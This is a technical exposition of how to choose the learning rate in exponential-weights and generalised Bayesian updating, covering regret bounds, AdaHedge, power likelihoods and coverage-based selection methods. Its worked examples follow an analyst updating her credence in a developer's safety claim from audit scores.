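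For squared error, the limit on eta depends on the scale of the data. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Mayo, Hadiji and van Erven, 2022) gives the limit as proportional to 1/Y², where Y is the largest absolute value in the data, and as 1 for log loss. Converting the data from fractions to percentages would therefore reduce a squared-error limit of 2 to 0.0002.

The audit losses are not mixable at any rate. The analyst's loss is q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s), where q is the weight she chooses for H, so it is linear in q. Suppose her current weight on H is 0.7. The mix loss is then below her average loss at scores of both 0 and 1. She would need a q above 0.7 to match the mix loss at 0 but below 0.7 to match it at 1, so no single q matches it at both. No constant bound is therefore possible for these losses, and the rate that minimises her worst-case bound falls as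 the number of audits grows.

### Setting the rate as data arrive

De Rooij and colleagues propose a version of Hedge, called AdaHedge, that sets the rate from the losses themselves. In each round they calculate the mixability gap, which is the forecaster's loss minus the mix loss. The gap is never negative, and Hoeffding's lemma limits it to eta/8 per round. The term eta × T/8 in the bound is thus a worst-case estimate of the total gap, and the actual total may be much smaller. AdaHedge uses the actual total:

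eta = ln(N) / (total mixability gap so far)

This makes the two sources of regret, ln(N)/eta and the total gap, roughly equal.

The learning rate starts at infinity, but the first-round weights are still equal because no hypothesis leads yet. With audit scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the rate is 2.31 after the first audit, 2.26 after the second and 2.08 after the third. A surprising score lowers it much faster. If the first score is 0.4 and the second is 1, the rate drops from 6.93 after the first audit to 1.04 after the second.

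Each time the rate changes, the forecaster recalculates every weight from the total losses instead of multiplying the previous weights. The final weights then depend on the order of the reports. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 give H a final weight of 0.697, and the same scores in reverse order give 0.687. AdaHedge therefore violates the order-independence condition that Bissiri and colleagues place on belief revision, although its purpose does not require that condition.

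For losses between 0 and 1, AdaHedge's regret is at most

2 × √(ln(N) × L × (T − L) / T) + (16/3) × ln(N) + 2

where L is the total loss of the best hypothesis. With two hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the worst case is L = 5,000, which gives a bound of about 89, compared with 59 for the best fixed rate. But if the best hypothesis has a total loss of only 100, the bound falls to about 22. AdaHedge doesn't need to know the number of rounds or the range of the losses. Multiplying every loss by 100 also multiplies the gaps by 100 and divides the rate by 100, so the weights stay the same.

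AdaHedge's main weakness is that a few difficult early rounds can lower the learning rate too far. The weights then become more even, which can produce larger mixability gaps and lower the rate again. De Rooij and colleagues construct an easy sequence on which Follow-the-Leader has a regret of at most 1, while AdaHedge has a regret close to its worst-case bound. Their FlipFlop algorithm alternates between the two methods and keeps its regret within a constant factor of the better guarantee.

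### Independent data and a constant rate

If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, a forecaster may want to know how well her final weights will predict the next one. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, answer this for someone who calculates exponential weights from n observations and forecasts with the weighted average of N predictors. They prove that her expected loss on a new observation exceeds that of the best single predictor by at most

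ln(N) / (eta × (n + 1))

The loss must be bounded, must not change too steeply with the prediction, and must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The learning rate eta must also be low enough. For squared error with data and predictions between 0 and b, any fixed eta up to 1/(4b²) is low enough. With b = 1, eta = 1/4, two predictors and 99 observations, the expected excess is at most 0.028.

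The proof removes one observation at a time from a set of n + 1 and recomputes the weights from the other n. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that, when eta is low enough, the new average forecast's loss on the removed observation is no greater than the predictors' average loss on it under the weights from all n + 1. This holds even though removing an observation raises the weights of the predictors that did badly on it. Since the observations are interchangeable, averaging over all the removals gives the expected loss on a new one.

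The result answers Lecué and Mendelson's question of whether exponential weights achieve the best possible order of error, ln(N)/n, for squared error. They do, but only at suitable learning rates. If the learning rate is above some constant, the method behaves too much like picking the predictor with the best record, and its worst-case expected error is of a larger order. A rate that shrinks towards zero as n grows also fails, because the weights stay too even. For Hedge with general bounded losses, by contrast, the best fixed rate falls as T grows.

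Even at a suitable learning rate, the guarantee bounds the excess error only on average over possible samples. For every learning rate, there are problems in which the excess error is of a larger order than ln(N)/n with a probability that doesn't vanish as n grows.

### What the bound means for a safety claim

An analyst who follows Hedge's weights from audit to audit can limit how far her total loss exceeds that of whichever hypothesis, H or not-H, does better in hindsight. That hypothesis may be false, as in the case of the lenient auditors. If H is false but each of 100 audits gives a score of 0.4, H has a total loss of 40 and not-H a total loss of 60. An analyst who starts with a weight of 0.5 on H and uses the best fixed rate of 0.24 has a total loss of about 42.95. Her regret, the excess over H's loss, is 2.95, which is within the bound of 5.89, but her weight on the false hypothesis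 has risen to 0.991.

The proof uses only the list of losses, not the content of H. The bound would still hold if H were the claim that the auditor's office is in Leeds, as long as the analyst kept the same losses.

The bound also doesn't cover the final weight, because the loss in each round depends on the weight before the report arrives. In the original example, with a credence of 0.7 and a score of 0.2, the analyst's loss is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 whatever her learning rate. Her updated credence of 0.886 affects her loss only if another audit follows. Regret therefore gives her no reason to prefer one learning rate to another if she expects to read only one report.

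She could bring the losses closer to the claim by having each hypothesis forecast the score. Suppose H forecasts 0.1 and not-H forecasts 0.4, and she uses squared error. The penalty difference is

D = (s − 0.1)² − (s − 0.4)² = 0.6s − 0.15

This loss is mixable at eta = 2, so she can forecast scores with a total squared error at most ln(2)/2 = 0.347 above the better hypothesis's. But at that rate, a score of 0.2 raises her weight on H only from 0.7 to 0.712. If she believed that scores were roughly normally distributed around the two forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.1, Bayes' rule would be equivalent to using the same loss with eta = 50, and her credence would rise to 0.913. The error bound at eta = 2 holds for any sequence of scores, but to justify using eta = 50 to revise her credence in H, she needs a probability model, which Hedge does not require.

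## How the learning rate sets the sensitivity of the update

In the forecasting example, raising eta from 2 to 50 changed the analyst's credence after a score of 0.2 from 0.712 to 0.913, with the same loss and starting credence. The effect is simplest in log-odds. Each result shifts them by −eta × D, so a graph of the new log-odds against D is a straight line with slope −eta. Doubling eta doubles the shift, whatever the analyst believed before. With the original audit losses, s for H and 1 − s for not-H, and eta = 2, an audit with no failures adds 2 to the log-odds. Each failed check out of 50 reduces this shift by 0.08.

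### The effect on credence

If L is the log-odds of H, the credence in H is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). The derivative of p with respect to L is exp(−L) / (1 + exp(−L))², which equals p × (1 − p). Since L falls by eta for each unit of D,

slope of the credence with respect to D = −eta × p × (1 − p)

The product p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The slope is exact only for very small changes, because it varies with the credence. With eta = 2, the table gives the slope at the starting credence and the exact results for two scores.

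| Credence before | Slope | Credence after s = 0.2 | Credence after s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.500 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| 0.7 | −0.420 | 0.886 | 0.413 |
| 0.95 | −0.095 | 0.984 | 0.851 |
| 0.99 | −0.020 | 0.997 | 0.968 |

The same good report raises a credence of 0.5 in H by 0.269, but a credence of 0.95 by only 0.034. The new weight of H is its old weight times its multiplier, divided by the weighted average of the two multipliers. For a score of 0.2, the multipliers are 0.670 for H and 0.202 for not-H. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, the average is 0.436, and H's weight grows by a factor of 1.54. If H starts with 95% of the weight, the average is 0.647, which is close to H's own multiplier, so H's weight grows by a factor of only 1.04.

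A small change in credence near certainty can still matter a great deal. If the credence in H starts at 0.95, the good report cuts the credence in not-H from 0.05 to 0.016, less than a third of what it was. If the credence in H starts at 0.5, the report cuts the credence in not-H from 0.5 to 0.231, a little under half of what it was. If the expected harm from deployment is proportional to the probability that H is false, the report removes a larger share of that harm in the first case.

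### The effect of changing eta

The updated credence also depends on eta, with slope −D × p × (1 − p), where p is now the credence after the update. A score of exactly 0.5 makes D zero, and the choice of rate then has no effect. For other scores the effect can be large. Starting from 0.7:

| eta | Credence after s = 0.2 | Credence after s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.759 | 0.634 |
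| 1 | 0.810 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.413 |
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.019 |

Onizuka (2026) points out in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* that as eta approaches zero, the evidence loses all influence and the old weights remain. As eta grows without limit, all the weight goes to the hypothesis with the smallest loss, which under log loss is the one that made the data most probable. Hypotheses that tie for the smallest loss share the weight in proportion to their old weights.

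A very high learning rate makes the update extremely sensitive to trivial differences. With eta = 100, the analyst's credence rises from 0.7 to 0.992 if a developer fails 24 of 50 checks, but falls to 0.041 if it fails 26.

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, derive a general version of this slope. They raise the likelihood to a power, which has the same effect as changing eta under log loss, and ask how fast the posterior average of some quantity changes. Per doubling of the power, the answer is ln(2) times the covariance, under the posterior, between that quantity and the log-likelihood. To apply this to the audit, let the quantity be 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false, and replace the log-likelihood with −eta × loss. The rate of change per doubling of eta is then

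−ln(2) × eta × D × p × (1 − p)

For a score of 0.2 and eta = 2, this is 0.084. Actually doubling eta raises the credence by 0.077, from 0.886 to 0.963.

They also raise the prior to a power and compare the two effects. In one case study, they predicted body fat from thirteen bodily measurements. Strengthening the prior moved the coefficient for wrist size towards zero and strengthening the likelihood moved it away, which showed that the prior and the data conflicted. The prior was narrower than they had intended, and when they rescaled it, the estimated coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86.

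The audit analyst can make the same comparison. After a score of 0.8, her credence is 0.413. Doubling her prior log-odds would raise it to 0.621, and doubling eta would lower it to 0.175. When the two changes have opposite effects, as here, her conclusion depends heavily on how she weights the prior and the score. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior until the disagreement disappears, since the prior may express real knowledge.

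### Scale and units

The product eta × D is a shift in log-odds, so it must be a pure number. If the loss has units, eta has the inverse units. Suppose a colleague records audit scores from 0 to 100, uses the losses s and 100 − s, and keeps eta = 2. A score of 20 now gives D = −60, so the exponent is 120 instead of 1.2, and the factor on the odds is about 10^52 instead of 3.320. Even if a developer failed 24 checks out of 50, the colleague's credence would rise from 0.7 to 0.9999, compared with 0.717 on the original scale. He needs eta = 0.02 to get the original results.

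The update depends on eta and the loss only through their product, so "eta = 2" cannot be interpreted without knowing the loss. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore ask anyone who publishes a generalised Bayesian update to state the scale and units of the loss along with the learning rate.

Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, explain why the loss alone can't determine the learning rate. Multiplying every loss by 100 doesn't change which hypothesis has the lowest expected loss, but it does change the posterior the analyst gets by combining the losses with a prior. Log loss avoids this problem because the probabilities of all possible results must sum to one, which fixes its scale.

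The effect of the learning rate also depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average. The audit score is the share of failed checks, so eta = 2 is a rate per audit. In an audit of 50 checks, each pass raises the log-odds by 0.04 and each failure lowers them by the same amount. An audit of five checks with one failure also gives s = 0.2, so it multiplies the odds by the same factor of 3.320. If the analyst fixed the rate at 0.04 per check, the five-check audit would multiply the odds by only 1.127. She might prefer a rate per check if she thinks that each check adds separate information, or a rate per audit if she thinks that the auditor's overall judgement matters and the number of checks does not.

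The total of the weights before rescaling is a poor measure of fit for her to use in choosing the learning rate from the audit itself. For a score of 0.2 and a prior credence of 0.7, the total is 1 at eta = 0, 0.708 at eta = 1 and 0.530 at eta = 2. When losses are never negative, the total cannot rise as eta rises, so no rate gives a larger total than eta = 0, which ignores the evidence.

Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, prove a similar result in possibility theory, which grades hypotheses from 0 to 1 and requires the highest grade, rather than the sum of the grades, to be 1. They conclude that "one cannot learn how well one knows something". Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, reach a compatible view for ordinary probability distributions. They argue that an analyst can't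 learn the rate by giving it a prior and estimating it together with everything else, but can learn it from separate data after deciding what the rate should achieve.

### The audit accuracy that a rate implies

A pass/fail audit gives eta a more concrete meaning. Let s be 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, and keep the losses s and 1 − s. A pass has a multiplier of 1 under H and exp(−eta) under not-H, and a failure has the reverse. The multipliers sum to 1 + exp(−eta) under both hypotheses, so the update has an implied likelihood:

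P(pass | H) = P(fail | not-H) = 1 / (1 + exp(−eta))

Because the audit has only two possible results, this is the only likelihood that fits. Using a given eta therefore amounts to believing that the audit gives the right answer with this probability, whether the claim is true or false.

| eta | Factor on the odds from one pass | Implied accuracy | Passes needed to go from 0.5 to at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
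| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 4 | 54.60 | 0.98 | 2 |

A credence of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of ln(99), or 4.595, and each pass adds eta, so the last column is 4.595 / eta rounded up. This calculation assumes that the audits make errors independently. An analyst who starts at a credence of 0.7 needs eight, four, two and one passes for the four values of eta, respectively.

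The formula can also be inverted to choose eta. Someone who believes that an audit is right with probability a should use eta = ln(a / (1 − a)), which is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 4.60 for 0.99. Few people have an intuition about whether eta should be 2 or 4, but many would have an opinion on whether a safety audit is right 98% of the time, the accuracy that eta = 4 implies. For someone who thinks the audit is less accurate than that, eta = 4 is too high for these losses.

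A single accuracy is a serious restriction, however. Suppose the analyst thinks that developers pass 95% of the time if their claims are true and 60% of the time if they are false. By Bayes' rule, a pass should add 0.46 to the log-odds and a failure should subtract 2.08. With the losses s and 1 − s, both shifts have size eta, so no learning rate can produce this result. Changing eta scales both shifts by the same factor, so to make a failure count 4.5 times as much as a pass, she has to change the losses.

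### Powers of a likelihood

With log loss, the exponential-weights update multiplies each old weight by the likelihood raised to the power eta. Compared with Bayes' rule, this gives the data less weight when eta is below 1 and more when it is above 1 (Holmes and Walker, 2017, *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*).

Suppose a developer passes a test with probability 0.9 under H and 0.5 under not-H. Under Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.8 and a failure multiplies them by 0.2. With a power of 0.5, the factors are the square roots of these, 1.342 and 0.447. To find the implied likelihood, let x be the probability of a pass under not-H. The probability of a pass under H is then 1.342x, the probability of a failure under H is 0.447 × (1 − x), and these must sum to one:

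1.342x + 0.447 × (1 − x) = 1

The solution is x = 0.618, which makes the probability of a pass under H 0.829. Halving the rate has the same effect as treating the test as less discriminating, with pass probabilities of 0.829 and 0.618 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. A rate of 2 gives 0.972 and 0.3, as if the test were more discriminating. As the rate approaches zero, both probabilities approach 0.732, and the test loses its ability to discriminate.

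McAlinn and Takanashi warn against the shortcut of rescaling the square roots under each hypothesis to sum to one. With that rescaling, a pass would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 1.342.

Kallioinen and colleagues describe changing the power as roughly equivalent to changing the number of independent observations. For example, two passes with a power of 0.5 multiply the odds by 1.342², which is 1.8, the same as one pass at full weight.

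A learning rate below 1 helps when a model overstates how much information the data contain. Holmes and Walker simulated 1,000 counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44, then fitted a Poisson model, in which the variance must equal the mean. The average of these counts is only about as precise as the average of 231 true Poisson counts with the same mean, because 3.33 / 14.44 = 0.231. If the prior is weak, a learning rate of about 0.23 would therefore give the posterior roughly the right width. The same problem occurs in audits when failures cluster, because 50 checks then contain less information than 50 independent ones.

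A lower power can also compensate for a wrong likelihood. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe a construction by Grünwald and van Ommen that shows how. Suppose H is true, but developers with true claims actually pass the test 80% of the time instead of 90%. The construction gives H the correct probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. It gives not-H these values:

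- pass: 0.8 × (0.5 / 0.9)^eta
- failure: 0.2 × (0.5 / 0.1)^eta

For each result, the ratio between H and not-H is then the ratio of the original likelihoods raised to the power eta, so Bayes' rule with these numbers gives the same posterior as the power update. But the values for not-H must be possible probabilities, so they can't sum to more than one. At eta = 1 they are 0.444 and 1, which is too much. At eta = 0.3 they are 0.671 and 0.324, and the missing 0.005 can go to a third result that never occurs. Any power up to about 0.33 works. The update is then Bayes' rule for someone who knows the true pass rate under H, even though the analyst started with the wrong one. She can't calculate the limit of 0.33 because it depends on the true pass rate, which she doesn't know.

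### Separate rates for separate audits

An analyst doesn't have to give every report the same rate. With two reports, the update becomes

new log-odds = old log-odds − eta1 × D1 − eta2 × D2

Suppose the developer's staff report a score of 0.1 and an independent auditor reports 0.4. With a learning rate of eta = 2 for both, the analyst's credence rises from 0.7 to 0.945. If she thinks staff audits deserve a rate of only 0.5, and keeps the auditor's at 2, her credence rises only to 0.839. These rates correspond to trusting a pass/fail verdict from the staff to be right 62% of the time and one from the auditor 88% of the time.

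Statisticians use the same device to combine data of unequal quality. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2023) gives experimental data full weight and raises only the likelihood of the observational data to a power. Lee and colleagues study models in which the rate runs from 0, which uses one data set, to 1, which uses both. They also describe work by Shen and colleagues that uses an earlier trial, such as a drug trial in adults, as evidence about another group, such as children. The earlier trial gets a reduced weight, which falls to zero as the data accumulate if the drug's true effects in the two groups differ.

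Separate learning rates can partly correct for double counting. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif observe that one can split a piece of information into two shares, with powers w and 1 − w, and recombine them exactly. When two auditors run the same 50 checks, as in the earlier example, the analyst can give their reports rates that sum to 1 instead of 2, which leaves her credence at 0.886 instead of 0.963. If the audits overlap only in part, the right rates lie in between, and she has to know how much the audits overlap to set them.

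The update stays coherent as long as the analyst ties each rate to a particular report and sets it without looking at the results. Multiplying the loss by that rate then gives a new loss, so the update still meets the order-independence condition, which *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) calls order-coherence.

The update violates this condition if the learning rate depends on the order in which the reports are read. Suppose the analyst uses eta = 2 for the first report, then becomes more cautious and uses eta = 1 for the second. With scores of 0.2 and 0.8, her final credence is 0.810 if she reads the good report first and 0.562 if she reads the bad one first.

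Revising the rate for all the reports at once causes a different inconsistency. After a score of 0.2 with eta = 2, her credence is 0.886. She then reads a score of 0.4 and decides that the rate should have been 1 for both reports. Starting again from 0.7 and applying both reports at the new rate gives 0.839, but continuing from 0.886 with only the second report gives 0.904. Her current credence and the latest report no longer determine her next credence, so she has to keep the old reports and recalculate.

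She might also lower the rate only when she dislikes the result. Suppose she uses eta = 2 after a pass and eta = 0.5 after a failure, on the grounds that auditors who find faults are often mistaken. If she applies this policy consistently, the order of the reports doesn't matter, because the policy is another loss function. But its implied likelihood gives a pass probability of 0.429 if the claim is true and 0.058 if it is false. Both are below one half, so if she expects most developers to pass, she can't defend the policy as Bayes' rule under her own beliefs.

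Many statisticians accept some incoherence to get a rate that suits the data. Martin and Syring don't consider coherent updating enough to justify the method, and judge it by how reliable its conclusions are over repeated samples. *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a rate estimated from the data lets the posterior concentrate around the loss-minimising hypothesis as fast as a suitable fixed rate would. The theorem is about samples that grow without limit, so an analyst who has read two audits and changed the rate in between can take little reassurance from it.

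## Methods for choosing the learning rate

Statisticians have proposed many ways to choose eta from data, and they disagree about what a good rate should achieve. Some want the posterior to settle on the best available model even when every model is wrong. Others want its intervals to contain the right answer with the stated probability, or its forecasts to be accurate. The rate from regret bounds is meant instead to limit a forecaster's total loss. A rate that achieves one of these aims can fail at the others.

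### Robustness to a wrong model

One obvious approach is to try several rates and keep the one that forecasts best. For each rate, the analyst goes through the data in order, forecasts each observation from the earlier ones, and adds up the log losses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that this tends to pick a rate close to 1 even when 1 works badly. Their alternative, SafeBayes, makes one change:

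1. List candidate rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each rate and each observation, calculate the hypotheses' weights from the earlier observations only.
3. Using those weights, average the hypotheses' log losses on the observation.
4. Add up these averages and choose the rate with the smallest total, or the highest such rate if there is a tie.

The change is in step 3, which averages the hypotheses' log losses instead of taking the log loss of their average forecast. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives a result probability 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. The average forecast is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.693, but the average of the two log losses is 1.204. These two values are close only when the hypotheses with most of the weight give the result similar probabilities. SafeBayes therefore penalises a learning rate if the posterior forecasts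 well only by mixing hypotheses that forecast poorly on their own.

Grünwald and van Ommen tested SafeBayes on linear regression, which predicts a quantity y from a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The standard model assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. They broke this assumption by tossing a coin for each observation. If it landed heads, y and all the inputs were zero; otherwise, y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The candidate models used between 0 and 50 of the inputs, taken in order, and the best model used the first four.

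The zero points made ordinary Bayesian updating perform badly, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. It gave most of its weight to models with far too many inputs, and over the first 100 observations its expected squared error was about three times that of the best model. When Grünwald and van Ommen allowed up to 100 inputs, it took even longer to recover. SafeBayes chose learning rates below 1 and quickly found the four-input model. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the observations carry almost no information. These results are averages over 30 simulated runs.

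When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule in this experiment. In a second experiment, which always used all 50 inputs, SafeBayes did better than Bayes' rule even when the model was correct, because the prior expected much larger coefficients than the true ones. The usual Bayesian method of choosing the rate, which maximises the probability of the data, failed badly in the second experiment when the model was wrong.

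Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose the faulty data to cause problems, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. SafeBayes is also slow, since 100 observations require 2,500 posteriors with their 25 candidate rates.

### Matching sampling variability

A different aim is to give the posterior the right width. Suppose an analyst estimates one continuous parameter, such as a mean, by minimising a loss. If she repeated the study, her estimate would vary from sample to sample. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) choose the rate that makes the spread of the posterior match this variation.

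Two properties of the loss determine the answer. Let J be its average curvature (second derivative) at the value that minimises the expected loss, and let I be the average of its squared slope there. With n observations and n large,

- the variance of the estimate across samples is about I / (n × J²)
- the variance of the posterior is about 1 / (n × eta × J)

These are equal when

eta = J / I

For example, let the loss be (theta − y)², where theta is a proposed mean and y is an observation. The curvature is 2, and the average squared slope is 4 times the variance of the data. The rule therefore gives eta = 1 / (2 × variance), which makes the update the same as Bayes' rule under a normal model with the correct variance. With log loss and a correct model, the average squared slope equals the average curvature, so the rate is 1.

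With several parameters, J and I are matrices, and Onizuka gives the rule as

eta = tr(J I⁻¹ J) / tr(J)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Nobody knows J and I exactly, so in practice the analyst estimates them from the data.

An earlier rule by Holmes and Walker matches a different quantity, the amount the analyst expects to learn from one observation, measured by how far the observation changes the slope of her log-density. The learning rate is the square root of the ratio of the expected gain under the fitted model to the expected gain under the actual distribution of the data. The two rules can give very different answers. For the earlier Poisson model, fitted to counts with mean 3.33 and variance 14.44, Lyddon, Holmes and Walker's rule gives 3.33 / 14.44, or 0.23. If the prior is fairly narrow and centred near the observed mean, Holmes and Walker's rule gives about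 the square root of that, 0.48.

The difference matters for credible intervals. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior weight, and its coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the target value. For the Poisson example, the large-sample formulas above give these results:

| Rate | Chosen by | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bayes' rule | 65% |
| 0.48 | Holmes and Walker | 83% |
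| 0.23 | Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 95% |

### Coverage of credible regions

Syring and Martin (2019) aim at coverage directly. They treat the observed data as if they were the whole population and draw new samples from them with replacement, a technique known as the bootstrap. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a starting rate and a level, such as 95%.
2. Draw many bootstrap samples, and calculate the posterior and its 95% region for each.
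3. Find the share of these regions that contain the estimate from the original data.
4. Lower the rate if the share is below 95%, raise it if the share is above, and repeat until the two agree.

Wu and Martin compared this algorithm with SafeBayes and the two matching rules in a study circulated in 2020 and published in 2023. They simulated a one-parameter problem, linear regression and regression with yes-or-no outcomes, using a wrong model each time. All four methods worked in some cases, but in others the model was too wrong for any learning rate to fix. Overall, Syring and Martin's algorithm stayed closest to the stated coverage across sample sizes and degrees of model error. Coverage is a fair test of intervals but not of SafeBayes, which has a different goal.

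Syring and Martin's algorithm requires a great many posteriors, each of which can take hours to compute for a complex model. Onizuka adds that the chosen rate depends on the level of the interval, so an analyst who wants both 90% and 95% intervals may end up with two different posteriors for the same data.

Two methods from 2026 try to get similar coverage at less cost. Onizuka starts from the same two large-sample distributions as Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, but chooses the rate that minimises a weighted Fisher divergence between them. This divergence measures how much the slopes of two log-densities differ. The result is

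eta = tr(J M) / tr(I M)

where the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. For a single parameter, this is J / I whatever M is, so nothing changes. With several parameters and equal weights (M the identity matrix), the rate is never higher than Lyddon, Holmes and Walker's, so the intervals are at least as wide.

Suppose there are two parameters, the curvature is 1 for both, and the average squared slope is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. On its own, the first would need a rate of 1 and the second a rate of 0.25. The two rules compromise as follows:

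| Rule | Rate | Coverage, first parameter | Coverage, second parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 0.625 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| Onizuka, equal weights | 0.4 | 99.8% | 87.9% |

Onizuka's rate is safer for the second parameter but still too high. In his simulations, too, the method tended to reduce the shortfall in coverage without removing it.

Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, accepts that one rate can't suit every parameter and asks the analyst to name the one quantity she cares about. She calculates a first posterior at any reasonable rate, eta0, and finds two numbers. U is the posterior variance of the quantity. W estimates how much its posterior mean would vary across samples:

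W = eta0² × sum over i of (c(i) − average c)²

where c(i) is the posterior covariance between the quantity and the loss on observation i. The covariance shows how far the posterior mean would move if observation i counted slightly more. The new rate is

eta = eta0 × U / W

and she then calculates the final posterior at this rate. For a mean with squared-error loss and a flat prior, one step gives 1 / (2 × variance), the same answer as before, whatever rate she started from.

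Tanaka's method is useful for losses with corners, such as the loss for a median, which is the distance between theta and y. This loss consists of two straight lines, so its curvature is zero wherever it exists, and averaging these curvatures to estimate J would give a learning rate of zero. The curvature of the *expected* loss isn't zero, but estimating it takes extra work, which the method avoids. Tanaka tested it on simulated data from regression with squared-error loss, quantile regression (which estimates medians and other quantiles) and a classification problem. Coverage was generally close to 95%, though it was still too low in some of the quantile regressions. The basic method needs two posteriors, whereas Syring and Martin's algorithm typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000 in the same experiments.

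Tanaka also extends the method to clustered data by treating each cluster as one observation. This would suit a large set of audits in which a single team's failures tend to occur together.

### Prediction

In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) used a predictive check to choose the learning rate for a model of how word meanings change over time. The check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. They needed a learning rate because the model fitted its data too closely, and the methods above were too slow or too unstable for it.

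For each learning rate, Zafar and Nicholls draw parameter values from the posterior and simulate a data set from each. They then use the log-likelihood to measure how well each simulated data set fits the parameters that produced it, and how well the real data fit the posterior mean. If the model overfits, the real data fit unusually well compared with the simulations. As the rate falls, the fit gets worse, until the real data fit unusually badly. They choose the lowest rate at which at least 10% of the simulations fit worse than the real data.

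In every real data set they tried, the chosen rate gave better predictions than Bayes' rule. They offer no theoretical guarantee and say that it is easy to construct cases where the method fails. One such case is the Poisson example, where counts with a variance of 14.44 fit a Poisson model far worse than simulated Poisson counts do, and lowering the rate doesn't improve the fit. No rate passes the check unless it is so low that the prior mostly determines the posterior.

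With enough data, choosing a learning rate by its predictions may bring little benefit. McLatchie and colleagues proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that, as the sample grows, the forecasts from any fixed rate approach those from the single best-fitting parameter value. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of normal data with a standard deviation of 1, using 1,000 observations and a weak prior. Lowering the rate from 1 to 0.25 changes the standard deviation of her forecast for the next observation from 1.0005 to 1.0020, a difference that no realistic test could detect.

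But the same change doubles the standard deviation of her posterior for the mean, from 0.032 to 0.063. The result is therefore no reason to think the rate is unimportant for credible intervals or for her credence in a claim. The result also doesn't apply to small samples. If the rate shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, the forecasts can still converge, but more slowly, because a lower rate reduces the effective number of observations. For example, a posterior with a rate of 0.01 and 10,000 observations is about as concentrated as one with a rate of 1 and 100 observations.

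Lee and colleagues hold out some of the data to infer the learning rate. They give the rate a prior, calculate the posterior for the parameters from the training data at each possible rate, and update the prior on the rate according to how well that posterior predicts the held-out data. One version, meant for forecasting, multiplies the probabilities of the held-out observations, each predicted separately. The other uses the joint probability of the held-out observations, and favours rates at which the posterior gives high density to the best parameter value.

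The two versions can disagree even when the model is correct. Suppose the data are normal with a true mean of 1.8 and a variance of 1, the prior for that mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and 100 training observations happen to average 2.0. With unlimited held-out data, the version for estimation selects a rate of 0.28, which widens the posterior enough to cover the true mean. The version for forecasting selects 0.10, which pulls the estimate towards the prior and close to 1.8. The average log loss on a new observation is only 0.014 lower at 0.10 than at a rate of 1.

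Lee and colleagues' main improvement is the ability to express uncertainty about the rate and learn it together with other settings of the loss. On simulated test data, their posteriors did better than those from ordinary Bayesian inference. In a large study of word meanings, the rates they chose were at or near the best available.

### What these methods do with three audits

The safety claim H is either true or false, and an analyst may have only a few audits of the developer. Suppose she has three, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. She starts with a credence of 0.7 in H and uses the losses s and 1 − s, where s is an audit's score.

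The matching rules of Lyddon, Holmes and Walker and of Onizuka can't be used here because they require the slope and curvature of the loss as a parameter changes gradually, and the only options are H and not-H. The predictive check and Lee and colleagues' method require a probability for each possible score, which she doesn't have.

Other methods run but give useless answers. Syring and Martin's algorithm resamples the three audits, and every resample favours H because every score is below 0.5. Whatever the learning rate, the 95% region for each resample contains H, the hypothesis with the lower loss. Coverage stays at 100%, above the 95% target, so the algorithm keeps raising the rate. SafeBayes also picks the highest rate on its list, because moving weight to H faster always lowers the total loss.

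Tanaka's theory doesn't cover a choice between two hypotheses, but his formula can still be calculated by setting the quantity to 1 when H is true and 0 when it is false. The formula gives 159 from a starting rate of 2, and 73 from a starting rate of 1. With only one audit, W is zero and the formula gives no value.

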